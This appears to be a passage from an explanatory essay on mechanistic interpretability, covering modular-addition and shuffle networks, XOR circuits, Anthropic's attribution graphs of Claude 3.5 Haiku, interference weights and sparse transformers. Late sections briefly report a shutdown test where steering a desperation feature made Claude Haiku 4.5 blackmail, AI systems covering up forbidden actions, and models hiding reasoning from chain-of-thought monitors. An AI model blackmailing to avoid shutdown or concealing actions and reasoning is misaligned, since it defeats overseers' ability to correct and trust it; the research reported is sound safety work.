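The method assumes that the units' values roughly follow a bell curve. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the method can't yet identify which ones to track. The Center has since organised a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve such methods. The contest also uses random networks, because doing the same for trained ones is "remarkably hard".

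### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have had more success with networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 is 11. The network receives two numbers and has to output their sum on the clock.

According to the history in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had learned this task. They found wave patterns throughout the weights and activity, and concluded that the network does trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles with identities such as:

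cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The network does this at several frequencies at once, usually three to eight. Nanda's group supported this explanation with ablation experiments, and the method later became known as the Clock algorithm.

Then Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use another method, which they called the Pizza. Such a network works from the midpoint between the two points on the clock face. The method a network learned depended on details of its design and training, and some networks seemed to use both. Since then, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* has proposed a single abstract algorithm to cover the different cases. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines both kinds of network and describes them only as "claimed to learn" clocks and pizzas.

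The length of this dispute is striking because researchers know the task, the data and every weight. But the rival explanations have in common that the networks represent numbers as positions on circles, and differ in how the networks combine those positions.

### Two explanations of a shuffle

A sharper conflict arose over networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given two of these shuffles, the network must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call the 120 shuffles, together with this way of combining them, a group.

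In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the idea behind the Clock to groups in general. They argued, with four lines of evidence, that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and finds the shuffle that matches the product. The trigonometric algorithm for clock arithmetic is a special case of this method.

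Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to "completely different conclusions". They thought that most hidden units check where a single card goes. Suppose a unit checks whether the fifth card ends up first:

1. The first shuffle moves the fifth card to some position. The unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether that is position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
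2. The second shuffle takes the card in some position and puts it first. The unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it takes the card from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
3. The two values add up to zero only if the positions match, in which case the fifth card does end up first.

A positive total activates the unit, which rules out that result. A second unit with the signs reversed covers negative totals. There are 25 such questions for five cards, and the answers identify the shuffle.

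Stander and colleagues also tested their account with causal experiments, so both groups had evidence from inside the network. Working out why the two groups disagreed took extensive effort. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to do interpretability research and be confident in the results.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The network uses matrices, as Chughtai had thought, but they act on a small set of vectors, and each shuffle only rearranges those vectors. For five cards, one set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Because the set is finite, each unit's inputs take only a few values, which Stander and colleagues had noticed.

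A third explanation could easily have prolonged the argument, but Wu and colleagues also proposed a way to compare all three. They turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network:

1. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates how far the correct answer leads all the others in the idealised version.
3. It calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Where the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right.

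If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network will be too different from the real one, so the guarantee will be weak but still true. The program also has to be faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, which would give the exact accuracy without any explanation.

Wu and colleagues' program, which used their own explanation, ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave them a useful guarantee. This is good evidence that those explanations were incomplete, though both described something real. For the other 55 per cent, the new explanation may be incomplete too, or the program may have been too cautious.

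### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

A proof of accuracy shows that an explanation is good enough to account for a network's performance, but it doesn't rule out other explanations that would do as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. (The S output of the five-gate adder is an XOR.) The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every unit in each circuit as a logic gate. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

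A single unit can have more than one interpretation that fits everything it does. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units in the network that might carry out their intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the units always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

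The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. The number of interpretations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, presumably because it had fewer units to spare for each.

Some of this abundance comes from the method. Deleting everything outside a circuit reveals which parts of the network could compute XOR alone, but some of those parts may contribute little when the whole network is running. The search also allowed only logic gates, so it could not describe a unit that outputs 0, 1 or 2 as adding, which is the best description. But interpretability researchers judge circuits by similar criteria, so someone who found only one of the 85 could have published it in good faith.

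Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because competing explanations may differ by only a single unit. They also consider whether the problem needs solving, since an explanation that lets people predict and control the network may be enough, even if others would work equally well. That position is reasonable by the four tests of understanding, as long as nobody claims to have found the one algorithm that the network uses.

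### The same accuracy with different circuits

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks that perform the same task equally well. It measures the size of a network's circuit as the smallest number of units that are enough to carry the answer. The test runs the network on one input but gives a few units the values they had for another input. Those units are enough if the output then matches the answer for the second input more than 90 per cent of the time.

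He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. They also studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and five models of the same design that another group had trained from different random starting points. The language models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. In these models, the researchers swapped attention heads, which move information between words, instead of single units. Each model has 144 attention heads.

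| Networks | Accuracy | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 recurrent networks | 100% | 2 units |
| 19 recurrent networks | 100% | 3 units |
| 1 recurrent network | 100% | 4 units |
| GPT-2 small | at least 98.9% | 3 heads |
| 5 models of the same design | at least 98.9% | 2 heads |

The threshold accounts for some of these differences. If the best pair of units carries the answer 91 per cent of the time in one network and 89 per cent in another, the two networks can get different circuit sizes even though they may work almost identically. He and colleagues saw a recurrent network's circuit size drop from 4 to 3 during training as its best three units crossed the threshold. The five newer language models all had a circuit size of 2, but raising the threshold to 95 per cent increased it to 3 in some.

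Other evidence doesn't depend on a threshold. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks and also found that equally good ones can solve a task in very different ways. The crab's stomach circuit can produce the same rhythm with very different channels and synapses.

The results of He et al. are more encouraging about single networks than those of Méloux et al. In each of the five newer language models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads was enough to carry the answer. A strictly defined question about a network can therefore have a unique answer, even when the broader question of which algorithm the network uses does not.

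He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a circuit. Researchers often test candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and report any that pass. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure still accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. Their alternative keeps collecting evidence until the chance of a false claim is below 5 per cent.

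They recorded their claims and the number of experiments they expected, then tried it on seven larger language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They established 220 of the 223 claims, most of them about how few attention heads are enough to carry an answer. Such a claim describes where the answer passes through the model, but not how the model computes it.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks work alike without first explaining either. Sun and Toneva checked the test on 600 networks built from six known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that used different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43, while the similarity between sorting and counting networks was 0.01. If the test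 is reliable, researchers could explain a small network and apply the explanation to a larger one that works the same way.

### Results on the four tests

As with the simulated chip, the prediction and intervention tests are informative only when people use an explanation instead of running the network. The explanation of the ten-weight network passes the prediction test because it gives the error rate almost exactly. For the shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues' explanation guarantees high accuracy in nearly half the cases. Nobody can yet do anything comparable for the 432-weight network.

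The replacement test gives a more favorable result. The Alignment Research Center used what it had learned to build networks by hand for all three list lengths. They are right 100, 99.99 and 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained networks in each case. However, the handmade network for ten numbers has 22 hidden units, compared with 16 in the trained network, and most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in the handmade one. The builders clearly understand the task, but only part of the trained network.

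Short explanations exist for the ten-weight network and, with some dispute over details, for modular addition and shuffling. For the 432-weight network, researchers can describe five hidden units in a sentence or two each. The other units may have an equally short description that nobody has found, or training may have produced a solution that doesn't have one. Researchers already know every weight, so more data about the weights can't settle which is true.

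## Circuit graphs of large language models

Nobody has fully explained a 432-weight network from AlgZoo, and large language models have billions of weights. Researchers have nevertheless published maps of what happens inside these models, but they use "map" to mean three different things.

| Map | What it shows | How far researchers have got |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Every unit and the strength of every connection | Complete for every model, but very hard to read |
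| Attribution graph | The features active on one prompt and their effects on each other | Published for many prompts, always with gaps |
| All-inputs graph | Every feature and every connection, whatever the prompt | Nobody has a readable one for a large model |

A connectome shows a connection whether or not the animal is using it, so only the all-inputs graph would be a true counterpart. An attribution graph is more like a record of which neurons took part when the worm backed away from one touch.

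The raw weights are hard to read partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He went back to an image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable units. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most units even in models with trillions of weights, though he calls this a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's results but notes that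 nobody knows whether they apply to commercial models with unpublished designs.

Most work on circuit graphs assumes that superposition is real and that researchers must first find the features.

### How to build an attribution graph

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token with a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to the values in that list. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The other layers, called MLPs, process each token's information separately, using units like those in simpler networks.

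Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trace a model's computation on one prompt:

1. They train a substitute for the MLP layers. It consists of features instead of units, and training pushes it to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while keeping very few features active at once. The original model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model.
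2. They fit the replacement model to one prompt. Wherever its values differ from the original's, they add the difference back as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and hold them fixed.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the features and connections that most influence the output.
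5. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. They test the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

The third step is simple arithmetic because the second has fixed everything that would complicate it:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with an activity of 2 through a connection of 1.5, from a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 1 through a connection of 2, and from an error node that contributes −0.5. The total is 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5, so "Texas" accounts for the largest part. (These numbers are invented.)

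Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers have to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of important inputs that the graph accounts for with features rather than with error nodes or pruned parts.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
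| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Grouping features requires more judgement. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

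### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a replacement model with 30 million features. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

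The graph contains two routes to the answer. In the first, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin". The second is a direct positive connection from "Dallas" to the answer.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them in the original model.

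| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

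The researchers found the "California" features by tracing a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. The swap is the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not answer "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that are not US states also worked, but the researchers sometimes had to activate those features more strongly.

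Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. The method holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. The tests are also coarse, because researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the layer where the change has the greatest effect.

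Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. It also presents a program that traces such circuits, sorts their parts into 64 clusters and uses a language model to describe each cluster. This program could replace much of the manual work.

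### What an attribution graph leaves out

Error nodes are the most visible gap. They affect the rest of the graph, but the graph doesn't show what causes them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal back to the request.

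A second gap arises because the graphs copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Earlier research on small models had shown that an attention head does this by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly shows that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, but not how it identified B as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add this information to the graphs.

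The graphs also leave out inactive features, though their inactivity may be what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, a method that works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

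Features may be the wrong units for a circuit graph. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. The expected "say during" node was a collection of narrower features, which larger replacement models split even more finely.

The replacement model can also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. Across pairs of features, the graph's ranking of influence had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the earlier feature, which is high enough for the graph to suggest experiments but too low for it to replace them.

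Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They add that this is hard to quantify, that their published examples are successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

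A success rate of a quarter is useful for discovering mechanisms that nobody had guessed, but much less useful for certifying that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that finding no dangerous reasoning with their method would be only modest evidence that none exists, because they could easily have missed it.

### Connecting every feature to every other

With an all-inputs graph, researchers would not need to build a new graph for each prompt. The connections between the replacement model's features are fixed, so researchers can in principle list them all. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "connectome" of the replacement model.

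The first problem is size. Thirty million features form 900 trillion ordered pairs. Signals run only from earlier layers to later ones, which leaves a little under 450 trillion possible connections, about 8 million times the number of synapses in FlyWire's map of the fly brain. Checking one connection per second would take about 14 million years. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, worry that a full account may eventually need billions of features. One billion features would have about 500 quadrillion possible connections.

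Most of these connections probably don't matter, but it is hard to tell which ones do, because superposition creates connections that serve no purpose, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights.

A tiny example shows where they come from. Suppose a residual stream of only two numbers has to carry three features. When active, each feature adds its own pair of numbers to the stream:

- A adds (1, 0).
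- B adds (−0.5, 0.87).
- C adds (−0.5, −0.87).

Three later features, A′, B′ and C′, detect A, B and C respectively, each using the same pair of numbers as the feature it detects. The strength of a connection is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. From A to A′ it is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. From A to B′ it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. Of the nine connections, three have a strength of about 1 and are useful. The other six have a strength of about −0.5 and exist only because three features share two numbers.

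These six cause no errors when A is active alone. B′ and C′ each receive −0.5, and since a feature can't have negative activity, they stay inactive. But if A and B are active together, A′ receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should. A model can tolerate this if A and B rarely occur together.

In this example one could ignore the weaker connections, but in real models some interference weights are as strong as useful ones. Olah and colleagues can identify interference weights by removing each connection and checking whether the model's predictions get worse, but nobody could do this 450 trillion times. They say avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

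A method that takes less computation gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this removed many puzzling connections, but it can also hide important ones. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the method gives their connection no weight.

Researchers have had more success on the narrow task of adding two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues considered all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. They could then make sense of most of the connections between those features. To calculate 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Another set estimates that the total is around 92, and combining the two results gives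 95.

Even for addition, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features from example texts alone. For instance, they took a feature for "6 + 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could correct such errors by checking every possible sum, but they can't check every possible input for a feature related to refusing harmful requests.

### Every connection in a one-layer model

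Interference may not be the only obstacle. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) listed all the connections in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. They connected its tokens, token positions, features and outputs directly instead of through the residual stream, and this increased the number of connections to about 331 million.

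They found a clear case of interference in how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the correct next token is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The connection usually has little effect because others outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues then removed connections, starting with those that affected the output least. They judged the damage by the increase in the model's loss, a measure of prediction error that was about 3.33 at the end of training.

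| Connections kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3 million | Large |

Removing the useless connections was therefore easy, but far too many remained. In a random sample, nearly half the connections improved the model's predictions on average. Counting only those with a statistically clear benefit, the whole model would still have tens of millions of helpful connections, more than the number of weights it started with.

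Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the connections, about 8 million, provide 90 per cent of the total benefit. They suspect that the main problem is the choice of features, and that the same model would have far fewer connections with better ones. If they are right, even a perfect method for removing interference would not make today's all-inputs graphs readable.

### What the connections reveal about features

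The connections contain useful information. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner compare two features that both seem to represent "green". Both are active when someone asks a model for the colour of grass, and they respond to similar texts and promote similar words. But suppressing the first has no effect on the answer, while suppressing the second changes it from "green" to "red".

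Their connections explain the difference. The first feature leads to features for writing colours as computer codes, and the second to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers therefore predicted that the first would matter if someone asked for the code for green. When they suppressed it, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

They then tested this more widely with ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 different information about the features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

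| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it, plus its onward connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the list of promoted words, but the best score is closer to chance than to a perfect score. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. The green features are more convincing because the connections led to a new prediction, which an experiment confirmed. Chalfie used the worm's wiring in much the same way to predict what its interneurons do.

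The researchers also tried the method on features related to desperation, using a test in which an AI model learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

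### Models trained to have readable circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the problem by training models whose raw weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training, so each unit has only a few connections. Researchers can then study the circuit in the model itself without building a replacement model.

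To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do each of a set of simple tasks. They did the same for a dense model, one without the restriction, that had a similar loss. On average, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

Gao and colleagues also removed only a task's circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task fell sharply. This rules out one of the problems with the XOR networks, in which many different parts could each do the job alone.

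*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

The sparser a model is, the worse it predicts text. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between capability and readability, but developers have little reason to train a weaker sparse model if they can train a dense one.

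Small circuits can also be misleading. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models can be small and easy to interpret without matching what the model does. Researchers who choose methods only for producing small circuits may therefore favour tidy but wrong explanations.

Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activity of each into that of the other. Training requires the combination to work when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the dense one, but would still have to check that the two circuits work the same way.

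### How the graphs do on the four tests

Attribution graphs do best on the intervention test. The Texas and California swap worked as predicted, but finer predictions are less reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

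The graphs are less useful for prediction because researchers draw each one after they know the model's answer. The Dallas graph suggests how the model will handle similar questions about other cities, but researchers have to check whether the model uses the same steps for them.

The replacement model only partly passes the third test. Ameisen and colleagues tested the best version for a small 18-layer model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement predicted the same token about half the time. The version fitted to one prompt always matches the original, but only because the researchers add the errors back.

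People had to interpret the graph to produce the short explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." That explanation omits the shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin and most of the active features. Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses their most consistent finding.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to explain models completely. (Lindsey led the 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku and is not the Lindsay who proposed testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks.) The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. It now prioritises research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to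 18 months.

One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve. Lindsey also gives reasons that have more to do with urgency:

- Developers often look for problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This may become less effective, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its earlier models.
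- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was going on inside the model at the time.
- Developers need to anticipate how training will affect a model's future behaviour.

The change therefore does not show that complete explanation is impossible. A team might put such a project aside because it is slow, even if it expected to succeed eventually. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls pragmatic interpretability.

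Anthropic's team still looks inside models to study how they reason and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction rather than only through features and their connections. It has made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, which don't require a complete map. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools on its working models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

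## What the neuroscience cases imply for AI models

The table below compares the six cases. Each map includes all or nearly all of its system's connections, except for an attribution graph, which covers only one prompt.

| System | Signs and strengths of connections | What the map leaves out | Known correct account? | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | No signs, and only synapse counts as a guide to strength | Peptides, how each neuron responds | No | Intervention and explanation for the touch circuit, none for the whole animal |
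| Crab circuit | Signs measured, strengths vary between animals | Neuromodulators, ion channels | No | Explanation, much of prediction and intervention, replacement in part |
| Fruit fly | Signs guessed from predicted transmitters, strengths from synapse counts | Peptides, internal states such as hunger | No | Intervention for two behaviours, prediction and explanation in part |
| Microprocessor | All that a simulation needs | The program it runs | Yes | None with neuroscience's methods, all four for parts of a chip with engineers' methods |
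| AlgZoo network with 432 weights | Exact | Nothing | Only for the task | Replacement in part |
| Language model (attribution graph) | Calculated for one prompt | Error nodes' causes, reasons for attention, inactive features | No | Intervention and explanation in part |

### Missing facts and missing concepts

These maps disappointed people for two reasons. The worm's and the fly's maps lack facts that behaviour depends on, such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits. The chip's netlist and the 432 weights contain everything needed for a simulation, but the people studying them either lacked the concepts needed to explain them briefly or used methods that didn't include those concepts.

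One way to tell these problems apart is to add data and see whether it helps. Recordings helped a great deal with the worm. After Creamer and colleagues used them to learn the signs and strengths of its connections, a model restricted to the real wiring predicted neural responses nearly as well as the differences between worms allow. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor in the chip but still didn't recover the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, while engineers can find registers and adders from the netlist alone.

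Neuroscientists keep finding facts that a connectome omits. In January 2026, Quanta Magazine covered experiments on astrocytes, non-neuronal brain cells that adjust neurons' activity and so affect mental and emotional states. A researcher quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* wants to supplement the connectome with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

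However, more data may not be enough to understand the worm. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both map brains themselves, acknowledge in *From Pixels to Minds* that the original plan to relate the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour has not led to a grand synthesis. They think this is because evolution keeps adding small fixes, some ingenious and some clumsy, and the resulting complexity makes it hard to extract a simple model that a person could grasp. If they are right, someone who filled every gap in the worm's map would face the same problem as the readers of the 432-weight network. Creamer's fitted model, a large table of numbers, already has this problem.

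### Which problem an AI model poses

A language model's weights resemble the chip's netlist. They omit what comes from outside, mainly the text that the model receives, just as the netlist omits the code for *Donkey Kong*. A brain's wiring diagram can also miss signals that peptides carry between neurons, but a language model has no undiscovered channels between its layers.

Attribution graphs have gaps, but researchers introduced these gaps by simplifying the model and can try to fill them by calculation. Kamath and colleagues have begun to do this for attention. So the main problem in understanding an AI model is missing concepts.

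According to Lillicrap and Kording, solving this problem would mean having an intermediate language that let people write a powerful image-recognition or Go-playing network without training it. The Alignment Research Center's handmade networks come close to this standard for the small task of finding the second-largest of ten numbers.

Such a language may not exist for everything a large network does. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of what people know about balloons: they are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. No short principle generates this list. Lillicrap and Kording also reported in 2019 that nobody could readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even the compressed networks.

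*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that an algorithm should be a much more compact description than the program that carries it out. By this standard, a network's full list of matrices is not an algorithm, even though it specifies every step. The paper leaves the required amount of compression open, as a function that one has to choose, so how short an explanation has to be is partly a matter of choice.

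A language model could therefore have a short explanation for some abilities, such as adding two numbers, but none for its store of facts. When researchers fail to explain an ability, they can't tell from the failure alone whether they lack the right concepts or whether no short explanation exists.

### How critics of complete maps use the precedent

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue against the idea that interpretability needs an exhaustive map of a model's features and their functions. They argue that making such a map becomes impractical as models grow, and that the worm's connectome shows that mapping a whole system is not sufficient to understand it.

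The argument about size is stronger, since the 30 million features found for Claude 3.5 Haiku have nearly 450 trillion possible connections. The worm's connectome is a poor match for the map that Hewitt and colleagues reject, because that map would include the function of every feature, while the connectome doesn't include the function of any neuron. The worm is good evidence for the weaker claim that a list of connections is not enough.

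Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for AI models' concepts, because they think people lack some of those concepts. In their view, people and models divide up the world differently, so a researcher who finds a "sentiment neuron" may be reading a human idea into it. They think explanations of AI models, like useful words, should be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. To demonstrate the approach, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing its other weights. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, another made them more varied, and a third stood for what the model treats as a good answer.

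In 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters. It is encouraging that people can learn a machine's concepts, but few people who study an AI model's weights will be as well prepared as a grandmaster studying a chess position.

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Seol (2026) makes the stronger claim that the gap between mapping a structure and explaining its function grows with size. The 6502 microprocessor has 3,510 transistors, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 50 million times as many. If the smaller system is hard to interpret even with complete knowledge of it, Seol reasons, adding that much complexity can't help.

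The 6502 microprocessor is completely mapped and engineers can explain it, although Jonas and Kording's methods failed to. AI agents have recovered readable code from larger circuits. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, because 432 trained weights have so far been harder to explain than a human-designed chip with thousands of transistors.

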